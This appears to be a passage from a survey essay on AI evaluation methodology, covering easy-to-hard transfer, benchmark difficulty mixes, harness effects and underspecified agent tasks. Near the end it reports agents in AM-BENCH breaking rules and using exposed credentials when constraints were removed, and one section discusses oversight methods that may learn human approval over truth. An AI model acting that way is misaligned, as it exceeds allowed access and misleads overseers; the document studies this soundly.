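oracle performance gap = (oracle's score − ordinary copy's score) / oracle's score

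Both scores are for the test set. If the oracle gets 80% and the ordinary copy 60%, the gap is 25%.

With reinforcement learning, the gap almost disappeared, ranging from −0.8% to 1.1% across four benchmarks and two sizes of Qwen2.5. With supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, it ranged from 4.7% to 36%. Chen and colleagues infer that the benchmarks' training and test sets are too similar, so doing well on unseen test items is no longer good evidence of generalisation.

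That can't be the whole explanation, because the test sets were the same for both training methods. Reinforcement learning may leave less room for memorising, since the model is never given a solution, only a signal of whether its answer was right. It also seems to have taught the models little that was specific to particular problems. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH rose from 68.8% to 74.0% with the whole training set, and to 73.6% with a tenth of it.

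The figures for supervised fine-tuning are also doubtful because the training lowered scores. The same model fell from 68.8% to 42.0% after training on the ordinary set's worked solutions, and to 64.2% even after training on the test problems. The gap between the two fine-tuned versions is therefore weak evidence about the benchmark. On HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions, the oracles' published scores are identical to the original models', which may be an error in the table.

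### Five specialists

Chen and colleagues then broke the overall score down by difficulty. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five levels, from direct use of a basic rule to reasoning from axioms, and used reinforcement learning to train a specialist model for each level. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's original scores and, below them, how many points each specialist gained or lost.

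| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 95.5% | 87.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% | 52.0% |
| Trained on level 1 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on level 2 | −1.5 | +4.0 | +6.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Trained on level 3 | 0.0 | +3.5 | +7.0 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| Trained on level 4 | −2.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | +6.0 | +5.0 |
| Trained on level 5 | −1.0 | +3.5 | +1.5 | −1.0 | +12.0 |

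The specialists' average scores were nearly identical, between 78.6% and 80.1%, although their scores at level 5 ranged from 52% to 64%.

The grid doesn't support a general rule about whether skill carries over better upwards or downwards. The researchers conclude that it carries over much better downwards, because the level 5 specialist scores 94.5% at level 1, while the level 1 specialist scores only 52% at level 5. But the original model scored 95.5% and 52% on the same tests, so neither specialist gained anything at the other's level. On average across the relevant cells, training raised scores by 2.4 points at higher levels and 0.9 points at lower ones. For the 3-billion-parameter model the order was reversed, with gains of 0.9 points upwards and 1.9 downwards. The original scores at level 1 also left little room for downward gains.

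The diagonal scores also need careful interpretation, because each specialist's score at its own level is for the same problems it trained on. On new level 5 problems, the 7-billion-parameter specialist for that level scored 52.5%, against 50% for the original model. Much of its 12-point gain may therefore be specific to the problems it trained on, though the new test is too small to be sure. Scores on the new test all move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 problems per level.

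The study's best evidence for hard training data comes from the new test. The original 3-billion-parameter model solved 22.5% of the new level 5 problems, the level 1 specialist 32.5%, the level 3 specialist 45%, and the level 5 specialist 47.5%. By Hase and colleagues' formula, level 1 training achieved 40% of the gain from level 5 training, and level 3 training achieved 90%. The specialists' scores are probably somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues chose the version of each specialist that did best on this same test.

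### How much depends on the training method

Kordi and colleagues found little transfer with supervised fine-tuning, so one explanation for the conflict is that reinforcement learning transfers better. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, compared the two methods on the same difficulty scales. One of their tasks is a word problem in which each step uses the result of the previous one, and difficulty is measured by the number of steps. They trained models on problems with one to five steps and tested them on problems with up to 18.

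After reinforcement learning, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate rose from 16% to 87% on problems with six steps, and from 3% to 27% on those with eleven or more. A 3-billion-parameter version rose from 44% to 87% at eleven or more. Supervised fine-tuning helped less, and on two other tasks it sometimes lowered scores at the harder levels below the original model's. This comparison is the clearest evidence that the training method matters, because the models and the difficulty scale stayed the same. But the harder problems only needed more of the same steps, which makes transfer about as easy as it can be.

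*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a theoretical and experimental paper, offers a reason for the difference. Its mathematical analysis implies that reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that leads to a right answer, while supervised fine-tuning strengthens only the strategies in the supplied solutions. A fine-tuned model then does worse if those solutions suit it badly. This would fit Kordi and colleagues' trouble with the MATH solutions.

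*The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning beats supervised fine-tuning on problems close to the training problems, but that the two methods perform about equally on distant ones.

### How much depends on the difficulty labels

If difficulty labels were random, "easy" and "hard" training data would be the same mixture, so training on either would work equally well and the share recovered would be 100%. Labels that only roughly match what is hard for models also move the share toward 100%. Kordi and colleagues found that human labels match model difficulty poorly, and they argue that earlier studies therefore overestimated transfer.

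This is a good reason to distrust a high share recovered, but it can't fully explain Hase and colleagues' results. Their model did worse on the harder items under every measure of difficulty, so the labels were not random. They also found strong transfer when they measured difficulty by how well other models learned the items.

The models' earlier training may matter as much. Hase and colleagues' main model had not been trained to follow instructions, so examples of any difficulty could help it apply knowledge it already had. Kordi and colleagues' models had already had that training, so they had less room to improve in this way.

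### How much depends on the model

Hard items may be useless to a model that can't solve any of them. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning on either levels 1 to 3 of MATH or all five levels. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better after training on levels 1 to 3, even on the harder levels, scoring 29.0% at level 4 and 14.9% at level 5, compared with 24.9% and 12.5% after training on all five. Training on a random sample from all levels, the same size as the easy set, gave even worse results than training on the full set, so the gain did not come from using less data. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the easy set and the full set gave almost the same overall score.

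The arithmetic of the training method suggests why. In the version that Yadav and colleagues and most of the other studies used, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and the training compares each attempt with the group's average. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to compare. With eight independent attempts, the chance of a mixed group is:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

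where p is the model's success rate on the problem. The chance is 8% if p is 1%, 83% if p is 20%, 99% if p is 50%, and back to 8% if p is 99%. The same problem can therefore be worthless to a weak model, instructive to a better one and worthless again to a very strong one. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise treats difficulty as relative to the model's current state.

Several results that seem to conflict fit this pattern. *Chart-RL* (2026) favours hard data for teaching a model to read charts, but the model already got about 20% of the hard tasks right when training began. On the easy tasks, the model soon levelled off at about 90%, and training on them slightly lowered its scores on both test benchmarks. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports very slow progress on hard programming problems because the model rarely earned a reward.

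Model size alone is a weaker explanation. Hase and colleagues found that models from 7 to 70 billion parameters recovered similar shares, and Kordi and colleagues found similarly weak transfer at every size they tested.

### Harder tasks and different tasks

Moving up a level within one task is a narrow kind of generalisation. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in five simulated settings, including an online shop, a household and a crafting game. In the shop, a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on hard tasks rose from 17.4% to 77.5% after training on easy ones, and to 81.4% after training on hard ones. Training on easy tasks therefore produced 94% of the gain that came from training on hard ones. In the other four settings, this share ranged from 64% to 94%.

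Much of what an agent has to learn, such as which commands the shop accepts, is the same for easy and hard tasks. That knowledge is useless in a new setting, where the gains nearly disappeared. Training in one setting changed the average score in the other four by between −3 and +7 points.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes a similar contrast. Training on small planning problems helped with larger ones under every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, but it helped very little or did harm when the same kind of problem was presented in a different form. Chen and colleagues also trained a model on 2,000 mathematics problems of similar content. It gained 7 points on the new problems most similar to these and lost 2.5 on the least similar, a kind of loss that a grid over difficulty levels would miss.

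### Tasks too hard for people to check

Developers need to train models on tasks whose results people can't reliably judge, such as writing a long proof or a new scientific argument. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. If skill and honesty carried over from easy tasks to hard ones, people would only need to supervise the tasks they can check. Based on their results, Hase and colleagues suggest that the problem may be easier than people had thought.

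A model that judges answers may generalize to harder problems better than one that produces them. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trains such judges on easier mathematics problems and finds that they remain useful on harder ones for picking the best of several attempts or supplying the reward in reinforcement learning.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the idea under harder conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In one experiment, a method that had learned to tell true from false on simple statements about which number is larger had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a word problem. The prompt also mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. A method that had learned what people approve of, rather than what is true, would pick the solution the character agreed with.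 Other experiments used training sets that had hardly any wrong or malicious examples, or that included political claims with no correct answer. None of the methods they tried, including combinations of several methods, was reliable on any of these challenges.

All of these experiments need hard items with known answers to score the results. They can measure how quickly transfer fades within the range that people can check, but not whether it continues beyond it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research tasks that lack a clear standard of success. One proposal for supervising them is to split each task into parts that people can judge, but the paper finds it unclear whether this works.

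## What an average over levels hides

A benchmark's average score depends on how well the model does at each difficulty level and on how many items the benchmark has at each level. Sun, Yu and colleagues put this into a formula in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. If a benchmark has n items, zᵢ is the difficulty of item i, and s(z) is the model's success rate at difficulty z, then:

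average score = (s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)) / n

Grouping the items into easy, medium and hard gives:

average score = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + w₃ × s₃

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the success rates at the three levels, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the levels' shares of the items. These shares, called the difficulty mix, weight the average even if nobody chose them, as the equal shares did when Falling, Flat and Rising tied.

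### How the mix can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models, A and B, take two tests. On the first test, 70% of the items are easy, 20% are medium and 10% are hard. On the second, 10% are easy, 20% are medium and 70% are hard.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average, mostly easy test | Average, mostly hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 20% | 80.5% | 35.5% |
| Model B | 80% | 65% | 45% | 73.5% | 52.5% |

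A's average on the first test is 0.7 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 20, or 80.5%. A leads by 7 points on the first test and B leads by 17 on the second, even though each model's success rate at each level is the same on both tests. If medium items remain 20% of the test, the two models tie when 52.5% of the items are easy.

The ranking can reverse because the two curves cross. If B were ahead at every level, it would lead on any test both models took, and the mix of levels would affect only the size of its lead.

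Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how much a benchmark's mix of difficulties can distort the gap between two models. The limit is the fastest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty, multiplied by the distance between the benchmark's mix and the mix the reader cares about. That distance is how far the items would have to move, on average, along a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 to turn one mix into the other.

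In the example, easy items are at 0 on the difficulty scale, medium items at 0.5 and hard items at 1. B's lead over A is −15 points on easy items, 5 on medium items and 25 on hard items, so it grows by 40 points across the scale. Turning the first test into the second means moving 60% of the items from one end of the scale to the other, an average of 0.6 per item. The limit is therefore 40 × 0.6 = 24 points, which is exactly how much B's lead changes, from −7 to 17.

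If a model's lead on the reader's preferred mix is larger than the limit, the benchmark must rank the two models in the same order. Calculating the limit requires knowing how the gap changes with difficulty, and anyone who knows that can calculate the average for the preferred mix directly. The distance between mixes is more useful on its own, because it can warn readers even when a leaderboard publishes only averages.

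### How uneven real benchmarks are

Sun and colleagues measured this distance for 25 popular benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science, medicine and other fields. For most of them, they ran 12 models of very different sizes on each item, up to 32 times each, and estimated the items' difficulties with item response theory. For the agent benchmarks, they used published results. They then rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1 and compared them with an even mix.

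Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a distance of at least 0.10. The two largest were 0.178 for ScienceQA, a school science benchmark, and 0.164 for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. If A and B took a test with ScienceQA's distance, its mix of levels could shift the gap between them by up to 7 points. That could be enough to put A ahead, because B leads by 5 points on an even mix.

An uneven mix is fine if it matches the intended use. An office whose work is 70% easy should prefer A, and an even mix would mislead it. Sun and colleagues recommend an even mix only as a default for people who don't know which difficulties matter. Suppose one model is 5 points better on average over the whole scale, but nobody knows at which difficulties it is better. An even mix always shows the 5 points. The researchers prove that any other mix can show a smaller lead or even a deficit, because the model's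 advantage may lie mainly where the benchmark has few items.

However, whether a mix is even depends on the difficulty scale. Suppose a benchmark's tasks take people between one minute and 16 hours. If the tasks are spread evenly by hours, half of them take more than 8 hours. If they are spread evenly by doublings of length, as on METR's scale, half take more than about 31 minutes. A model with a two-hour horizon would do far better on the second mix. ADeLe's ability score stays the same when a benchmark repeats its hard items, but it involves a similar choice of scale because it gives most levels equal weight.

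When difficulty is rescaled to each benchmark's own range, a benchmark of primary-school sums could have an even mix of levels and still contain nothing hard for a current model.

### Progress between the items

A benchmark may also have no items in part of its difficulty range. Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap covering at least a tenth of the scale. The 2024 edition of AIME, the mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, and its five largest gaps together cover half the scale. Having few items isn't the only cause, since HumanEval has 164 programming problems and still has a gap of 0.165.

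Sun and colleagues consider a model whose training improves it only within one stretch of difficulty. If that stretch fits inside a gap between item difficulties, the improvement can leave every item's success rate unchanged, so rerunning the model won't reveal it. If the stretch is wider than the largest gap, it must contain at least one item, and enough reruns will reveal the change.

This is a worst case, and the logistic formula the researchers used to estimate difficulty makes it unlikely. Suppose a gap is two units wide, and training raises a model's ability from half a unit below the middle of the gap to half a unit above it. Its success rate on an item in the middle would rise from 38% to 62%. But it would rise almost as much on the items at the edges, from 62% to 82% on the easier one and from 18% to 38% on the harder one.

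Training a model on a single level can still produce narrower gains. The five MATH specialists, for example, had nearly equal averages but very different scores at the hardest level.

Sun and colleagues built BenchFill to fill gaps in difficulty. A language model rewrites existing items until other models' results place a new version near the middle of a gap, and people then review the new item. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 33% on average, close to the best possible reduction of 35%. One item in the middle of a gap can show a change, but it gives a poor estimate of how a model would do on other items of that difficulty.

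### Trends that cancel out

Even if a benchmark covers every level well, changes at different levels can cancel out in the average. If a new model scores 10 points higher than an older one on easy questions and 10 points lower on the same number of hard ones, their averages are the same.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, propose this as an explanation for some emergent abilities, where scores barely change as models are trained with more computing power and then rise sharply. They compared 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They sorted the questions into ten difficulty levels and scored each model by the probability it gave the correct option, which can show changes that a count of right answers misses.

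As training compute increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again. At first the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average hardly moved. The average began to rise when performance on the easiest questions started rising again. Wu and Lo found similar patterns, to varying degrees, on five other sets of questions.

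One of the hardest questions asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 29% to an option that would be right without the word "doesn't", and only 18% to the correct one. A somewhat better model might do worse on this kind of question because a model has to know some physics to be misled by it.

Wu and Lo's sorting of the questions may exaggerate the contrast, because they set the levels using the smaller models' results and then plotted the same models' performance. Suppose the very smallest models give all four options equal probability, and slightly larger ones favour the first option for no good reason. Questions whose correct answer comes first would then count as easy and show a rise, while the rest would count as harder and show a fall. Their example of an easy question fits this explanation.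 The correct answer is the first option, and the average probabilities drop steadily from 44% for the first option to 9% for the last.

Wu and Lo also extended the two trends to predict the sharp rise in the average, and did better than a single S-shaped curve. But they located the start of the rise from results that already included it, and fitted their trends to the models below that point. Someone making a real forecast wouldn't know where the rise would begin.

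### Levels with different content

Each point on a curve by level is also an average, and it can mislead in the same way. *OCTAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 combinations of a model and an agent program on building 180 complete browser games. Each game has ten requirements, such as enemies finding a new route after the player destroys a wall. The researchers scored each requirement's difficulty from features such as how many parts of the game it connects, then divided all 1,800 requirements into four equal-sized levels.

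The pass rate fell from 39.5% at the easiest level to 29.3% at the hardest, a drop of 10.28 points before rounding. But the requirements came from four kinds of task, and within each kind the curve looks very different:

| Kind of task | Share of requirements | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players' requests, desktop | 42% | 18.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.5% |
| Players' requests, mobile | 42% | 37.8% | 34.7% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
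| Mechanics from commercial games | 11% | 56.9% | 49.1% | 47.9% | 49.7% |
| Expert designs | 6% | 72.1% | 63.3% | 65.7% | 72.7% |

When Li and colleagues gave each kind of task the same share of the requirements at every level, the drop from easiest to hardest shrank from 10.28 points to 0.33. Most of the original drop must therefore have come from the mix of tasks, which shifted from kinds the models handled well at the easy level toward kinds they handled badly at the extreme level.

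Some of the flatness within each kind of task may come from the scoring. About 20% of the games were missing or judged unable to run, and all their requirements counted as failures, regardless of difficulty. But this would shrink a real drop by only about a fifth. More likely, the difficulty labels have little to do with what is hard for these models.

GPT-6 Astra judged the requirements by reading the games' code, and it was much stricter than people who played the games. On 241 judgements that the researchers could compare, it gave a pass 47% of the time and the people did so 76% of the time. If it was stricter about complicated requirements than simple ones, that would also have affected the curve.

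### Tests made only of the hardest items

Some benchmark makers keep only hard items so that strong models don't all score close to 100%. This can make a competent model look incapable. Suppose a model judges 95% of sentences correctly, and a benchmark maker writes 2,000 sentences and keeps only the 100 that the model gets wrong. The model will score 0% on the finished test if it gives the same answers again.

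*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests whether models notice grammatical errors in 30 languages, and uses a milder form of this selection. Linguists wrote sentences, half with an error and half without, and kept only those that at least two of five models misjudged. The researchers then chose the hardest 100 sentences for each language. One Finnish example uses "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand", where the correct form is "Thaimaahan".

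The researchers scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect judgements, 0 for guessing and −1 if every judgement is wrong. The median score was −0.02, even with each of the 53 models in its best configuration. The highest was 0.36, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which judged about 68% of the sentences correctly. Its score rose to 0.94, and GPT-5.5's rose from 0.18 to 0.90, when the researchers used a sample of valid sentences that they had not selected for difficulty. The models could therefore detect ordinary errors well, and their low scores came largely from the choice of sentences.

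The selection also explains how a model can do worse than guessing. Qwen 3-235B scored −0.34 although it was not one of the five models used to choose the sentences, probably because it tends to make the same mistakes they do. The scores can't show which languages a model handles best, because the researchers picked the hardest available sentences separately for each language.

Burkert and colleagues explain these limits clearly, but their broader conclusion, that models write a language more fluently than they understand it, needs more caution. It rests partly on the fact that models did well in translation but scored close to chance in grammar. The researchers favoured difficult sentences in both tests, but they required each sentence to fool several models only in the grammar test. Part of the contrast may therefore come from how they built the tests.

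### Choosing the weights openly: ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions and explains its weights. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. Each game has several levels, here meaning stages that the player must complete in order. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

For each completed level, the foundation compares the model's number of actions with roughly the median number among people who completed it:

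level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

The weights increase with each level. In a game with five levels, they are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Caps limit the extra credit for needing fewer actions than people, and a model that completes only four of the five levels can't score more than 10/15 for the game. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Suppose a model matches people on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions as they do on the fourth, and never completes the fifth. Its level scores are 100%, 100%, 100%, 25% and 0%, and its score for the game is 47%. With equal weights and no squaring, the score would be 70%.

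The foundation gives a reason for each choice. The first level counts least because it is a tutorial that a player can sometimes complete by luck. Squaring penalizes wasteful trial and error more heavily. Scoring each level separately keeps the long ones from dominating the result. In one game, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five, so a model's performance on level 1 would barely affect a total count. Separate scores also show where a model begins to struggle.

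Averaging scores across games hides where a model fails. Suppose each game has five levels, weighted by level number. A model that matches people on the first three levels of every game and then gets stuck scores 40%. A model that matches them on every level of 40% of the games and gets nowhere in the rest also scores 40%. The average doesn't show that the first model stops at the same level in every game, while the second model's ability varies from game to game.

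### How the test setup changes the score

In March 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was Claude Opus 4.6's 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference came mostly from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

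*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with the second kind of harness. The model scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The harness also affects how much other settings matter. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the other harness, it stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% over the same range.

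It is more accurate to treat both of Astra's scores as results for a model and a harness together. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in crediting the harness for the near-perfect result, because preserving a model's own reasoning doesn't tell it how to play. Some harnesses do include a strategy for particular games, and one of these raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

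The harness can also change the shape of a curve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. A curve drawn from the official results would have dropped to zero after the first level, and a reader could easily have mistaken a memory problem for an inability to solve harder puzzles.

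### The case for a single number

A curve for every model and benchmark is too much information for someone choosing among fifty models. Splitting the results by level also makes each score less certain, because each level has fewer items than the whole test.

Unlike curves on separate benchmarks, a single number can also be used to compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' results connect their benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It used the logistic formula with a whole benchmark in place of each item, which gives every model one capability score. The curve is less steep for a benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty. The combined scale is also less affected by floors and ceilings, because easy benchmarks separate the weaker models and hard ones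 separate the stronger models.

The resulting numbers accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The median for individual benchmarks was 62%, among the 18 that had enough data. This is good evidence that the models' abilities rise together closely enough for one number to be informative.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't describe a model completely. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. A programmer who chose a model by overall capability alone could therefore miss the best one for programming.

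### What a good report by level contains

A report can give an average for quick comparison along with the figures behind it. For models A and B, the main table might look like this, assuming 200 items per level and written answers that are almost impossible to guess:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Model A | 95% ± 3 | 60% ± 7 | 20% ± 6 | 58% |
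| Model B | 80% ± 6 | 65% ± 7 | 45% ± 7 | 63% |

Readers who expect mostly easy work can apply their own weights and see that A suits them better. The margins show that the models clearly differ at the easy and hard levels, while the 5-point difference at the medium level could be due to chance. For a multiple-choice test, the table should also include the guessing rate for each level.

Evaluators should explain who or what set the levels and whether the tested models' own results played a part. If the levels contain different kinds of task, a second table should separate them, as Li and colleagues recommend for difficulty, source and platform. If evaluators kept only items that models had failed, they should describe the selection and give results on an unselected sample.

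The report should also describe the setup in enough detail for others to repeat the test, including the harness, tools, reasoning effort, length limits and number of attempts. Counting blank, unreadable and cut-off answers separately at each level helps readers tell wrong answers from technical failures. When the evaluator changes the items, a version number keeps readers from mistaking a change in the test for progress by the model. Burkert and colleagues use version numbers for their subset of hard translation sentences.

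Publishing the result of every attempt on every item lets other researchers regroup the items when a better measure of difficulty appears. Evaluators who keep their questions secret to prevent contamination can still publish these results by identifying each question by a number and giving its level and task type.

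## Removing information from a specified task

Most of the benchmarks described so far use specified tasks. If an evaluator compared a model's score on one of them with its score on a separate, more open-ended benchmark, the difference would be very hard to interpret as a measure of how the model handles less complete requests.

Suppose a model fixes 75% of the bugs in an automatically graded software benchmark. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on professional work from 44 occupations. A task takes a professional seven hours on average, and experts compare the model's work with a professional's. They judged Claude Opus 4.1's work to be at least as good in 47.6% of comparisons. If the same model had both scores, the 27-point gap could come from the subject, the length of the tasks or the grading. The two scores are also on different scales, since a model exactly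 as good as the professionals would score somewhat over 50% on GDPval, not 100%.

GDPval's tasks are open-ended, but each request includes the task's full context, which Patwardhan and colleagues list as a limitation. They also report that performance fell when they gave the model less context. That comparison is much easier to interpret because the work stays the same.

### One task, several requests

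The cleaner method removes information only from the instructions and keeps the task and its success test fixed. For example, a folder might contain three sales files called 2024, 2025 and 2025-draft.

| Version | Request |
|---|---|
| Full | Write a script that reads the 2025 sales file and saves each region's total to a file called "totals". Don't change the sales file or open the payroll folder. |
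| Goal removed | Write a script that reads the 2025 sales file. Don't change the sales file or open the payroll folder. |
| Context removed | Write a script that saves each region's total sales to a file called "totals". Don't change the sales file or open the payroll folder. |
| Constraints removed | Write a script that reads the 2025 sales file and saves each region's total to a file called "totals". |

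The same test is used every time, and it checks that "totals" contains the right figures for 2025, that the sales file hasn't changed and that nothing opened the payroll folder. If a model passes in 90% of attempts with the full request and 40% with the context removed, the missing file name explains the drop, apart from chance. The altered items that evaluators use to detect memorisation differ because they still state the whole task.

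Without the goal, the model could count the sales, average them or draw a chart, and it has almost no way to infer that somebody wants regional totals. Without the context, it can look in the folder. If the folder held only one sales file, the missing name wouldn't matter, but with three files the model has to guess or ask. Without the constraints, it will probably pass anyway, since it doesn't need to open the payroll folder to add up sales. Removing a sentence therefore doesn't always remove information the model needs.

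### Which losses change the outcome

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, dealt with this by running agents on every reduced request. They drew tasks from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (software tool use), SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) and TheAgentCompany (simulated office work). From the first two, they kept only tasks that each of three models had solved at least once in three attempts. Too few of TheAgentCompany's tasks met that standard, so from that benchmark they accepted 13 tasks on which models reached at least half of the intermediate goals on average.

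A language model then divided each request into pieces of information and rated how much each piece mattered and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers deleted one or two pieces, had an agent attempt the reduced request several times, and classified the request by the results. A reduced request is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed but the results vary, and benign if every attempt succeeds.

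They also discarded reductions that created a different but complete task. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" might become "Find me all users", which an agent can carry out perfectly and still fail the original test.

It is safer to classify requests with information removed by their results than by their wording. One payroll request no longer included the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings, but it still specified a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings", so most people would know to calculate the totals.

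The final set has 285 reduced requests. The table gives the average share that models solved at least once in three attempts, with and without a simulated user to answer questions.

| Source of the tasks | Full request | Reduced request | Reduced request, with a user to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

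The size of each drop depends on how many losses of each kind the researchers included. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14% of the requests with outcome-critical losses, 73% of those with divergent losses and 90% of those with benign ones. Pu and colleagues chose 50, 30 and 20 of these requests, respectively, so the model's average was 47%. With equal numbers of each, it would have been 59%. These shares are hidden weights in the average, like a benchmark's difficulty mix, and they don't reflect how often people leave out something important.

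The near-total failure on outcome-critical losses also follows largely from the definition, as it did with CMiLBench's hardest level. The full-request scores have a similar bias. The three models that had to solve every MCP-Atlas task all scored 100% on the full requests, which includes any lucky successes. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models that Pu and colleagues used in the same way scored 88% to 96% on the full requests, so a small part of the MCP-Atlas drop may be due to luck.

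One could also draw a performance curve over the amount of missing information. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 60.5% of the requests that lacked one piece and 38.7% of those that lacked two. For the other four models, the drop was between 4 and 14 points. But the 38 requests that lacked one piece came from different tasks than the 62 that lacked two, so this comparison loses the main advantage of the method, which is that the task stays the same. Removing one piece and then two from the same task would be better.

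### Goals, context and constraints

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reductions to each of its 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a report from access logs. Each task has a full request and six reduced ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per request, for 20,160 runs in total.

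Finishing the task and obeying its rules were scored separately, and a run counted as a success only if the agent did both. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the last column is an estimate.

| Request | Finished | Obeyed the rules | Success | Asked a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
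| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Removing the goal or the context from the request mostly stopped agents from finishing the task. When only the constraints were missing, agents finished about as often as they did with the full request, but they broke rules that the request no longer stated.

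The reduced requests behind the 0% in the last row did more than leave out the rules. In one task, the agent has to find meeting times and draft an invitation. The full request forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the description of the validation tool warns that it exposes credentials. The version with missing constraints drops the warning and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this instruction fails. The result therefore shows that agents use what a request invites them to use, but it is little evidence of whether they would respect an obvious boundary that nobody had mentioned.

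A model's rank on full requests was a poor guide to its rank on reduced ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 84% of the full requests and DeepSeek's V4 Flash on 82%, but on the reduced requests GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 17% and V4 Flash 25%. The order of the five models stayed the same in the estimates that allow for answers to their questions, so GPT-5.6 Sol probably didn't rank below V4 Flash just because it stopped to ask questions that nobody answered.

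Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information in all three categories. Pu and colleagues found the opposite when they tested Gemini 3 Flash on TheAgentCompany's tasks. The model solved 30% of the requests when they deleted a detail and 19% when they replaced it with a vague phrase, such as "a specific shade of blue" for an exact colour code. They suggest that a vague phrase encourages a confident wrong guess, while a missing detail is easier to notice.

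The two studies also differed in how much they removed. Pu and colleagues either deleted a detail or made the same detail vague, but Huang and colleagues' versions with missing context often left out more than their versions with ambiguous context. In a sales report task, for example, the ambiguous version still named the tool for submitting the result, while the version with missing context did not.

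### Acting on the wrong thing

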